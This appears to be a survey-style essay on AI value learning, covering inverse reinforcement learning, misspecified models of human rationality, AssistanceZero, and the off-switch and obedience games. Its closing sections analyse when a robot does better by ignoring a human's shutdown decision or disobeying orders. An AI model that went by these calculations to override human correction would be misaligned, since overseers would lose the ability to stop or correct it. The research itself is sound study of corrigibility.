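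These replies have different consequences for value learning. If the student just doesn't know which career is better, a true reward function may exist, and the machine can treat w as an unknown. If "better" is vague, several weights are acceptable and none is the true one. If the careers are on a par, scoring each with a single number misdescribes them. The practical advice in the last two cases is much the same, which is that the machine shouldn't treat one career as better.

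The student may also avoid the choice without finding a weight. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under a mild condition, someone torn between two values who works them out in more detail has some chance of discovering an option that is better on both. She might find, for example, that running a music school would give her more security than law and more fulfilment than playing. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, but a machine that fixed w at the start would have no reason to help her look.

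### Whether rationality requires a complete ranking

A defender of reward functions could answer that a rational person would rank the two careers, and that the machine should use that ranking. The usual argument for ranking them is the money pump, a series of trades that a person is willing to make one by one but that leaves them worse off. Suppose the student has the better-paid legal job. She is willing to swap it for the music job, since neither is better. She is then willing to swap the music job for the ordinary legal job for the same reason, which leaves her in law on lower pay.

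Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a reply by Elliott Thornley, which Sami Petersen later formalised. The pump works only if the student ignores what she has already given up. If she refuses anything worse than an option she has turned down, she may still move to music, but she won't then take the ordinary legal job. This rule makes her choices depend on her history. A musician who never had the better-paid legal job could reasonably accept the ordinary one, and an observer who saw only those two decisions might wrongly infer that their preferences differ.

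Many decision theorists accept that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, although Johan Gustafsson has defended at length the money-pump argument that it does. If those theorists are right, a person could be perfectly rational and still have no reward function for a machine to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that many utility functions are too hard to maximise exactly, so trying to can waste a person's limited thinking time.

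### What a reward function can still represent

Most defenders of IRL can treat a reward function as a compact summary of how a person ranks outcomes, without believing that the function exists in the person's head. It can depend on whatever matters to the person. For instance, a reward based on the current state and action can't easily express the value of keeping a promise unless the state includes a record of promises made.

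This flexibility makes the function harder to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The person may like apples more than oranges, but a utility function defined over whole histories could instead assign 1 to exactly this sequence and 0 to every other. That function fits the data perfectly but is useless for predicting what the person will want tomorrow, much like the greedy reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

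Designers can also use different rewards in different contexts. People are usually willing to trade price against quality when they buy groceries, or time against comfort when they travel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single scale in such narrow settings, as long as the machine's task is also limited.

A machine that maximises its total reward across contexts can have an incentive to steer people into the contexts that score higher. Suppose a tutoring program earns 6 points for a good answer in a maths lesson and 9 for one in casual conversation. If it maximises its total for the day, it has an incentive to talk the pupil out of doing maths. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the program should rank outcomes only within a given sequence of contexts and have no preference between sequences. They don't know how to engineer this at scale, and they concede that keeping the machine uncertain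 about the utility function might also prevent such behaviour.

Uncertainty also answers part of the career problem, because a machine that doesn't know w has a reason to consult the student, just as it would if no correct w existed. But *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether they have one. In a standard assistance game, every possible value of θ corresponds to a complete reward function. Designers could instead let θ stand for a set of such functions, like the sets used earlier to represent incomplete preferences. This is close to the remedy that Benavoli and colleagues favour.

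Spizzirri replies that a machine with several objectives must still choose one action, so it has to weight them, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. This causes little difficulty in the student's case, because the machine can ask her, and if neither career is better, picking either is not a mistake. The reply is stronger for a machine that moderates millions of posts and has to balance free expression against safety. It can't ask a person about every post, and any consistent pattern in its decisions amounts to a weighting that nobody chose.

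### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms for its role, negotiated by the people it affects, instead of with anyone's preferences. They argue that training on human feedback already works somewhat like this. Raters usually judge which answer is more truthful or follows the instructions better, not which one they would enjoy. Their ratings are therefore evidence about a standard, which the reward model approximates.

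The standard for a general-purpose assistant would be what a good assistant does. A good assistant would help the student understand both careers without favoring either. It would give more weight to her lasting values than to a passing request, and it would leave her free to change those values but not manipulate her. It would also refuse to help her harm others.

This has an advantage when values change. Suppose the student becomes a lawyer and later adopts a way of life that makes money unimportant to her. If she had only learned new facts, the machine could serve her better-informed preferences. But neither set of values need be better informed, so an instruction to satisfy her preferences doesn't determine which set to use. The role at least forbids the machine from pushing her towards whichever values are easier to satisfy.

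Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that a good assistant still has to find out what each user wants. It therefore still has to separate what users want from the mistakes they make. Agreement on the norms also doesn't guarantee that they are good. *Position* (2026), which also rejects preference matching, objects that negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. It proposes a minimum set of non-negotiable objectives, but somebody would have to choose them.

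### Thick models of value

Written norms are often too vague to apply. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI told to "be helpful" when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Providing them would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the concepts would do some of both. The instruction doesn't determine which kind of help is right.

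Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which are structured representations of what people value, why they value it and how their values and norms fit together. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "courage" and "health" do. Thick models of value are meant to distinguish values from addictions, fads and social pressure, to represent shared norms as well as individual wants, and to give guidance in new situations.

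The structure comes from restricting what can count as a value or norm. A model might include only things that are part of living well, which would exclude getting rich when it is only a means to something else. It might require a norm to be based on what a community practises, or a value to remain beneficial from many points of view. It might also require a new value to improve on an old one. For example, when honesty and tact conflict, respect for the other person can explain which should come first.

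The most developed example is the moral graph, by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviewed people about questions such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some wanted it to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. When they reflected on what mattered in the choice, they mentioned letting her consult trusted mentors and connect the decision with her own faith. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. These judgements link the values into a graph, which the researchers use to identify the wisest ones. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

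That is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but weaker evidence that it finds their values. The interviewer may have suggested some of the gentler answers. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that in a long dialogue with an AI, it becomes hard to tell what a user thinks from what the AI proposed and the user accepted. The procedure also selects values without using them to write ChatGPT's reply. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

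Learning thick models from behaviour would again require a planner. Edelman and colleagues describe a method that identifies norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. To use it, a machine must already have a model of what people would do if they followed only their own desires.

### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things they never get a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Someone who has never encountered a scorpion has never shown this preference, and nobody has shown a preference about disasters that have never happened. But people easily predict such preferences, even for strangers, because a scorpion threatens things that almost everyone values, such as health.

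De Font-Reaulx suggests that machines could do the same by inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is what o is worth in itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference the person expects o to make through another outcome xᵢ.

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0. She believes that a vaccination would cut her chance of catching it from 20% to 8%, and she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake. The vaccination is then worth (0.08 × −10) − (0.20 × −10) = 1.2 to her. If she thought she was immune, it would be worth nothing. A machine can predict from her dislike of the flu that she will want the vaccination, and it can infer from her getting vaccinated that she wants to avoid the flu.

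De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL might instead conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding, because a utility function represents how she ranks outcomes but not why. This overstates the difference. IRL already separates an action's immediate reward from its later effects, and de Font-Reaulx acknowledges that reinforcement learning has the basic tools for this. The difficulty, as Cao and colleagues showed, is that behaviour in one environment doesn't determine how to divide an action's total value between the two. The example avoids this difficulty by assuming that vaccination has no value in itself.

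The proposal restores some of the reasons that preferences leave out, but it assumes more rationality than IRL does. Besides assuming, as IRL does, that people's actions serve their values, De Font-Reaulx assumes that their values serve each other to the degree implied by their beliefs about cause and effect. If Miriam wanted to avoid the flu, believed the vaccine worked, had nothing against needles and still saw no point in getting vaccinated, the inference would fail.

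De Font-Reaulx cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain computes expected values in roughly this way. But the proposal gives every outcome a single number, so it doesn't account for the student who can't rank two careers. It also leaves open what a machine should do for someone who smokes only because they wrongly believe smoking is harmless.

### From "is" to "ought"

Spizzirri applies Hume's argument, mentioned earlier, to IRL and assistance games, arguing that both turn facts about what people do into instructions about what a machine should do. Someone who picks one answer over another may be acting on principle, following a whim, trying to fit in, misunderstanding the options or hoping to influence the machine's later behaviour. In Spizzirri's view, assuming that the person has a utility function and estimating it only moves the problem to that assumption, which is itself normative.

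The charge describes IRL fairly but is weaker as an objection. IRL infers a fact about what a person wants from facts about what the person does. Designers add the "ought" when they decide that the machine should help people get what they want, and Russell states that premise openly as the first of his three principles. Role norms and thick models need such premises too, so the gap between "is" and "ought" is no reason to prefer them to IRL.

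Spizzirri also argues that any fixed target will become outdated as AI changes the world. For example, once an AI can write convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, "transparency" could mean either clarity or faithfulness, and a reward for transparency learned earlier doesn't distinguish between them. Spizzirri accepts fixed targets for limited tools, but wants more autonomous systems to keep revising even the concepts they use to represent values. Spizzirri says it is an open question whether anyone can build such a system.

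The philosophers Wright and Sparks (2023) object in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* that Russell's machines infer what people want without also considering whether there is good reason to want it. Their companion paper, *Human-centered AI* (Sparks and Wright, 2023), compares Russell's picture of people, which comes from economics, with one based on Aristotle, in which a rational person has good ends as well as effective means.

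One example is Ebenezer, who sacrifices his relationships and every other interest to make money. His choices are perfectly consistent. Russell's machine would check that Ebenezer isn't mistaken about what he wants and then help him get richer. An Aristotelian machine would assume that his true aim is the amount of money that fits into a good life.

Another example is Sherlock, an addict who keeps taking a drug although he judges that he should stop. The economic machine has to decide whether his words or his actions show his true preference. It could treat his wish to stop as a preference about his preferences, as Armstrong's proposal does. But Sparks and Wright see no reason within the economic model for that higher-order preference to take priority. Sherlock would become just as consistent if the machine helped him stop minding that he takes the drug. The Aristotelian machine treats his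 judgement as evidence of his aim and his drug use as weakness of will.

Sherlock's case doesn't require giving up reward functions. Evans and colleagues' algorithm can already infer that someone gave in to temptation, so a machine with a suitable planner could follow Sherlock's judgement. It would need a normative assumption, but the Aristotelian machine makes one too. But no planner gives the Aristotelian answer for Ebenezer, because he makes no mistake by his own standards.

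Helping Ebenezer live differently would therefore mean overruling a desire he endorses. Sparks and Wright concede that this looks paternalistic, and that reasonable people disagree about what a good life is. They consider a thinner standard, based on John Stuart Mill's work, under which the machine defers to people unless they would harm others. But if Ebenezer harms only himself, that machine would help him get richer, just as Russell's would.

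An Aristotelian machine would also have more to learn, because it would need to know how the things people choose contribute to a good life. Sparks and Wright admit that inferring good ends from behaviour seems less secure than inferring preferences. The machine's conclusions would also be harder to check, since nothing Ebenezer chooses could refute the claim that he has the wrong goal. Researchers can at least test a model of his preferences against his next choice, although a model can pass that test and still be wrong about what he values.

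## What a wrong model of human rationality costs

Every planner that researchers have proposed is wrong about people in some way. Mathematicians and experimenters have directly tested whether a roughly right planner still leads to a roughly right reward, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of error in the planner. Someone could therefore defend the rational planner as a good approximation only if its errors are of a kind that leaves the reward roughly right.

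### Errors that each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a machine with the wrong planner still learns the right reward. Call the planner it assumes f and the person's real planner g. The machine sees the policy g(R), where R is the person's true reward function, and settles on a reward function R′ for which

f(R′) = g(R)

In other words, R′ would have led the assumed person to act as the real person did. The assumed planner is *robust* to the real one if R′ is equivalent to R for every R. The definition supposes unlimited data, so any failure comes from the assumed planner rather than a shortage of examples.

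Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether reward functions R and R′ are equivalent. The lenient standard requires them to make the same policies optimal. The strict standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the machine can't carry out the best policy and must use another.

The Boltzmann model does well by the lenient standard, because it leads to the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose a driver has three routes home, worth −30, −31 and −33, and takes them on 60%, 15% and 25% of evenings. No Boltzmann-rational driver with these values would behave like this, but the machine still correctly concludes that the first route is best. It fails the strict standard because it wrongly concludes that the third route is better than the second. By that standard, the Boltzmann model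 tolerates only a wrong value of β.

The driver from earlier sections who underestimates the coast road's travel time by six minutes fails even the lenient test, because they take the worse route most often.

A machine that assumes perfect rationality has no margin for error by either standard. It fails the strict standard even when the person is perfectly rational, because optimal behaviour doesn't show how the person would rank the inferior policies.

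Maximum causal entropy falls between the two. By the strict standard, it allows for only a wrong weight on randomness, its counterpart to β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, by the lenient standard, the person must act like an entropy-maximiser whose reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, a condition with no simple description.

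Even the two standard models of noise aren't interchangeable. Suppose one turning leads to a single route and another leads to two routes, each worth half a point less. An entropy-maximiser gets a bonus for randomising. If that bonus has a weight of 1, they take the second turning on 55% of trips, although its routes are worse. A machine that applies the Boltzmann formula at each turning would wrongly infer that the second turning is better.

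### Slight errors without a guarantee

Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment. They presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct reward, but showed two years later that it may not.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the yes-or-no standards with a distance between reward functions. They first remove differences that can't affect how a reward ranks policies, such as those from potential shaping, then rescale both rewards to the same size and compare what remains. The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies identically, about 0.5 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they rank policies in opposite orders.

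A wrong β still does no harm by this measure, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward, but small errors of other kinds can do a lot of harm.

With β = 1, a driver for whom the motorway is better by 0.01 points takes it on 50.25% of evenings. If the coast road were better by the same amount, the driver would take the motorway on 49.75% of evenings. The two reward functions are opposites, so their distance is 1, yet the policies differ by only half a percentage point. A planner that is wrong by that much can lead a learner to infer the opposite of what the driver wants. Skalse and Abate prove that every planner whose output varies continuously with the reward has this weakness, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy planners.

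If the roads really differ so little for the driver, the result is less serious than it sounds, because a driver who takes the wrong road loses only a hundredth of a point. But a driver with β = 0.001 and a difference of 10 points would behave in exactly the same way, and would lose 10 points on each trip by the wrong road.

The problem with discounting comes from potential shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out at a given discount factor and so make no difference to behaviour. Suppose a driver discounts each step by 0.90, but the machine's model uses 0.91. Suppose also that a reward function adds 910 points for entering a petrol station and subtracts 1,000 for leaving at the next step. At 0.91 the two cancel, since 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so the model allows them in the inferred reward. At the driver's real discount factor, they are worth 910 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 10 points, which is enough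 to make someone visit a petrol station they don't need.

Errors about chance work similarly. If a bet wins 1,000 points on heads and loses 1,000 on tails, a machine that models the coin as fair will value the bet at zero. If heads actually comes up 51% of the time, the bet is worth 20 points on average.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor or model of the environment is even slightly wrong, no guarantee tighter than 0.5 is possible. This result holds for almost any sensible planner. The discount factor is a particular worry in practice, because published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely.

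However, these examples need enormous rewards that cancel almost perfectly, and an algorithm that penalises large rewards, as Ng and Russell's does, would be unlikely to infer them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single problematic pair of reward functions is enough to invalidate the guarantee. Restricting the candidates, for example to simple rewards, might restore it if the true reward is still among them. The theorems therefore show that IRL can fail when the planner is slightly wrong, not that it usually does. Guaranteeing that it won't fail requires further assumptions about what people want.

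### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan look for such assumptions in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, after proving a negative result of their own. They consider a machine that observes continuous actions, such as a driver's speed, and picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. For any finite set of recorded actions, they construct a planner, describing how the person actually chooses actions, that is almost identical to the one the machine assumes in every state and for every reward, yet the machine's squared error is more than half the largest possible.

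The construction alters the planner only at the exact actions in the records. Suppose the machine has recorded speeds of 58.7 and 61.3 miles per hour. The real planner could match the machine's model except that people with one particular set of wants have a narrow spike of probability at each of those speeds. The spikes are too thin to change the overall distribution much, but they make the records far more likely under those wants, which the machine has dismissed. Hong and colleagues regard this as contrived, and it is hard to think of a human bias that would produce it.

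Their positive result rules such spikes out. It requires both planners to be *strongly log-concave*, which roughly means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely can't become more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never send them back to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the planners

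The divergence is relative entropy, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how strongly the choice probabilities respond to the reward. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error, so improving the human model steadily lowers that bound.

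Hong and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game. Small divergences didn't lead to large reward errors, either for simulated biases or for one estimated from real people's demonstrations. They also found a simple navigation problem where the log-concavity condition fails.

Skalse and Abate object that the bound measures the numerical distance between rewards, which can be small even when the rewards lead to opposite policies, as with two tiny rewards of opposite sign. The bound also assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They set aside the ambiguity about which reward fits best to study model error alone, but Skalse and Abate's worst cases, such as the petrol station example, arise when ambiguity and model error combine.

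The bound is reassuring when a few known features determine the reward and the planner is nearly right. It is much less reassuring for the driver with the six-minute misjudgement, because that driver's choices are far from the machine's predictions.

### Mistakes that reveal more than perfect choices

The example of the optimist near a dangerous hole, whose known bias helped an observer, comes from *Human irrationality*. In that paper, Chan, Critch and Dragan measured how much different biases reveal about a person's rewards. They started from the standard calculation of an action's value and changed one part at a time. Changing the probabilities produced optimism or an overestimate of one's control over events, changing the rewards produced loss aversion, and changing the discounting produced several kinds of short-sightedness. They modelled eight types of irrational person, each in several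 degrees.

The researchers simulated these people in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. The machine knew the exact type and degree of irrationality and applied Bayes' rule. With enough data, seven of the eight types, all except loss aversion, had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. A strong form of optimism revealed the most.

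Noise in a person's choices can reveal more about what they value. A perfectly rational driver takes the motorway every evening whether the view from the coast road is worth five points or nothing. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 takes the coast road on 27% of evenings if the view is worth five points, and about once in 400 evenings if it is worth nothing. Short-sightedness can have a similar effect. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged and stayed in lane regardless of how much they liked speed, while a short-sighted driver who liked speed started to overtake on the right.

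The comparison used the most informative degree of each bias. Many other degrees, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result doesn't mean that people's actual mistakes are helpful.

Chan, Critch and Dragan then had the machine treat biased people as rational but noisy, and some of its conclusions were worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. They scored the machine by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. A machine that starts with 64 equally likely rewards and learns nothing scores 4.16. One that is misled into giving the true reward a probability of 1% scores 4.61. The machine did better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong degree than when it assumed people were rational but noisy.

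They used simulated people because a researcher needs the true reward to score an inferred one, and nobody has direct access to a real person's. The same problem affects nearly all the evidence on this question. Asking people what they want doesn't solve it, because the researcher then has to assume something about how wants lead to answers. If that assumption is wrong, the check is wrong too. Simulations can show how much harm a given error would do, but not which errors real people make or how common they are.

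### Assuming too much rationality or too little

If a designer has to guess β, it seems safer to guess low. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) simulated people with four values of β, ranging from random behaviour to nearly perfect choice. They trained a machine on demonstrations from these simulated people, pairing each true value of β with each of the four as the machine's assumption. They used 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations in a grid world and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds.

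When demonstrations were scarce, the machine did best if it assumed people were less rational than they were. With more demonstrations, it became more important to assume the correct level of rationality. Overall, slightly underestimating people's rationality did less harm than overestimating it.

A calculation with the driver gives the same pattern. Suppose the view is worth either five points, which makes the motorway better by one, or seven, which makes the coast road better by one. The machine initially treats the two values as equally likely. The true value is five, the driver has β = 1, and on the first evening the driver happens to take the coast road.

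| β the machine assumes | Belief in the wrong value after that trip | Belief in the right value after 7 motorway and 3 coast trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 88% |
| 1 | 73% | 98% |
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |

A machine that assumes too much rationality treats a single mistake as near proof of what the person wants. Assuming too little leaves it less certain after the mistake, but it then takes longer to learn the person's actual preferences.

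This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β is harmless, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and a machine that is free to choose any scale for the reward. A machine with a few demonstrations and a prior belief about how large rewards are meets neither condition. Bajgar and colleagues also measured how much probability the machine gave to the best action compared with the demonstrator, so their experiment doesn't directly show how far the inferred rewards were off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a wrong β can affect learning, since their machine learned best from an ideal teacher when it assumed some noise.

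The loss from a wrong β can also be bounded by an amount that depends on the person being observed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that chooses the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus for acting randomly, whose weight the machine knows. After n rounds, the machine's worst shortfall across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. If the machine has the wrong weight on entropy, the guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is.

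That is far more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results because the assumptions differ. Villin and colleagues restrict the candidate rewards, observe the expert in several environments and measure failure by lost reward. Misjudging a driver who is nearly indifferent between two roads therefore loses almost no reward. The guarantee is less useful for an expert with a strong, persistent bias, because the extra error grows with the expert's own mistakes.

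### Building houses with AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the most ambitious test of how the human model affects the help people receive, rather than what a machine infers. In it, a person and an assistant build a house together in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas most earlier assistance games had no more than about ten possible goals.

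The building site is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house, while the assistant sees only the site and what the person does. Both players earn a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. The assistant doesn't know the design, so early in training it placed most blocks wrongly and, as a result, learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated prediction from action. Their neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan. With one simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's placements and removals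 from 200 to 158.

The assistant has to train with a simulated human, and the researchers compared eight:

- Two were rational or close to it. One used the AlphaZero method to plan towards the finished house. The other used PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality.
- Three imitated people. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, half of them with a human helper. One model learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both.
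- Three combined imitation with planning, by a method called piKL. An imitation model suggests what a person might do, and a search favours the suggestions that bring the house closer to completion. Each of the three started from one of the imitation models.

The researchers measured how well each model predicted real people's actions and how fast it built alone. The prediction score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person did, so lower is better:

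| Simulated human | Prediction score, people building alone | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (Boltzmann-like) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero (planning) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning, all sessions | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The rational models built more than twice as fast as people and predicted their actions very badly. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated until it fell far behind real builders. Adding planning to imitation made the predictions slightly worse but brought the pace close to people's. Shifting weight from imitation to reward took the simulated human from building more slowly than people to building faster.

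Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the combined models did best, completing more of the house while reducing the simulated human's work. Those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. The researchers attribute this to the assumption that people are rational or Boltzmann-rational.

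This is good evidence that a human model can be too rational to train a useful assistant. It is weaker evidence against Boltzmann rationality in general, because only one of the eight models was Boltzmann-like, and a noisier version might have built at a more human pace. The test partners were also simulated, and six of the eight came from recordings of the same five people, so an assistant trained with any of those six had an advantage when it was tested with the others.

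In the final experiment, sixteen people each built the same house five times. The first build was practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with an expert human helper, with the new assistant, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. The new assistant had trained with the combined model based on all the sessions. Participants needed significantly fewer placements and removals with it than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones itself.

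No participant worked with an assistant trained on a rational model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much less such an assistant would have helped real people. It does show that an assistance game can produce useful help at this scale when the human model is reasonably accurate.

The researchers also knew what the participants wanted, because they had given them the blueprint. This let them train and score everything, including the imitation models, which learned how people act when their goal is known. Reddy and colleagues used practice tasks for the same purpose. The approach relies on the normative assumption that participants wanted to build the house in the blueprint. Someone designing their own home might change their mind halfway through or copy a neighbour's roof without liking it, and the experiment didn't test how the assistant would respond to that.

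### Language models as stand-ins for people

Laidlaw and colleagues would like to train chat assistants in the same way. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant doesn't know, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. This would give the assistant a reason to ask questions when a request is unclear. Its training would depend on how accurately a language model imitates people.

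*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu et al., 2024) compared the predictions of several language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large collection of real choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would choose the option with the higher average payout more often than they really did. For example, a 50% chance of $100 has a higher average payout than a certain $45, but many people would take the $45. The models made the same error when asked to act as a person instead of predicting one.

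The models did much better at inferring people's preferences from their choices, and their inferences correlated strongly with those of human observers. Liu and colleagues explain this by people's own tendency to assume that others are rational when interpreting their behaviour. Agreement with human observers therefore doesn't prove that a model's inferences are correct, since the model and the observers may be making the same mistake.

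Current language models are much more capable than the ones in that study and may predict gambles better. If the bias persists, a simulated user would make too few mistakes, as the AlphaZero builder did, and an assistant trained with it would get too little practice at handling them. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training the simulated user further on real conversations, which should make its behaviour more lifelike. But those conversations, unlike the Minecraft sessions, don't come with a blueprint of what each person wanted.

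## Whether a machine defers to a person it models as irrational

Researchers expect assistance games to be safe because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it. That reason is weaker if the machine models people as irrational, because it then expects them to decide badly, including about whether to switch it off.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study how uncertainty about the goal changes this. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot moves first and has three options:

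- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene. The human gets U.
- It can switch itself off. The human gets 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows the action and gets U, or switches the robot off and gets 0.

A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the human either U or 0, whichever is larger. For every value of U, that is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off, so it is also at least as good on average:

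E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good, because waiting carries no penalty and the human will stop the action in the 1% of cases where it is bad.

The argument works only if the human's decision depends on U. If lightning were equally likely to disable the robot whether the action was good or bad, the robot would learn nothing by waiting for it and could always do at least as well by choosing for itself.

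### How much error the robot tolerates

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and waiting for a perfect human is worth 6. Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

Acting is worth 2, so waiting is better only while the person's error rate, ε, is below 0.4. If the person errs 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3 and the robot should wait. If the person errs half the time, waiting is worth only 1 and the robot does better by acting.

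A more confident robot tolerates less human error. If the robot believes the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10ε. Waiting is better only when ε < 1 − p, that is, when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
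|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the result in the last row as a general corollary. A robot that is certain what the human wants will defer only if the human is perfectly rational. The researchers don't regard every refusal to defer as a fault. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

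A robot also has more reason to defer when the possible loss is larger. If a bad outcome loses 500 points instead of 10, a robot that is 99% confident should still defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time. Overconfidence is most harmful when the robot also underestimates how bad its mistakes could be.

For a human who makes Boltzmann errors, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that separates these influences. Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

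σ² × (human's sensitivity to U) − |μ| × P(human overrides the robot's best guess)

Sensitivity is how much the human's probability of allowing the action rises with each extra point of U, averaged over the robot's belief. The second term is the robot's expected loss if overrides were random. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain enough, and the human sensitive enough, that the first term exceeds the second.

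In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to choose a good action to propose, and this loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers who make a robot extremely uncertain to try to guarantee deference could therefore make it less useful.

### Obedient robots and faulty ones

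A year later, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied robots that learn from the orders they receive. On each round, the human orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks the human would like best. If its model of the human is correct, the best possible robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. This best robot always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. The less rational the human is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it takes longer to learn from the noisier orders.

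The results change when the model is wrong. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features the human cared about obeyed less often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient and did little harm. As an example of missing features, suppose a robot models people as caring only about the size of a coffee, with larger either always better or always worse. A medium coffee is then never the best choice, so the robot will never bring one, however often someone orders it.

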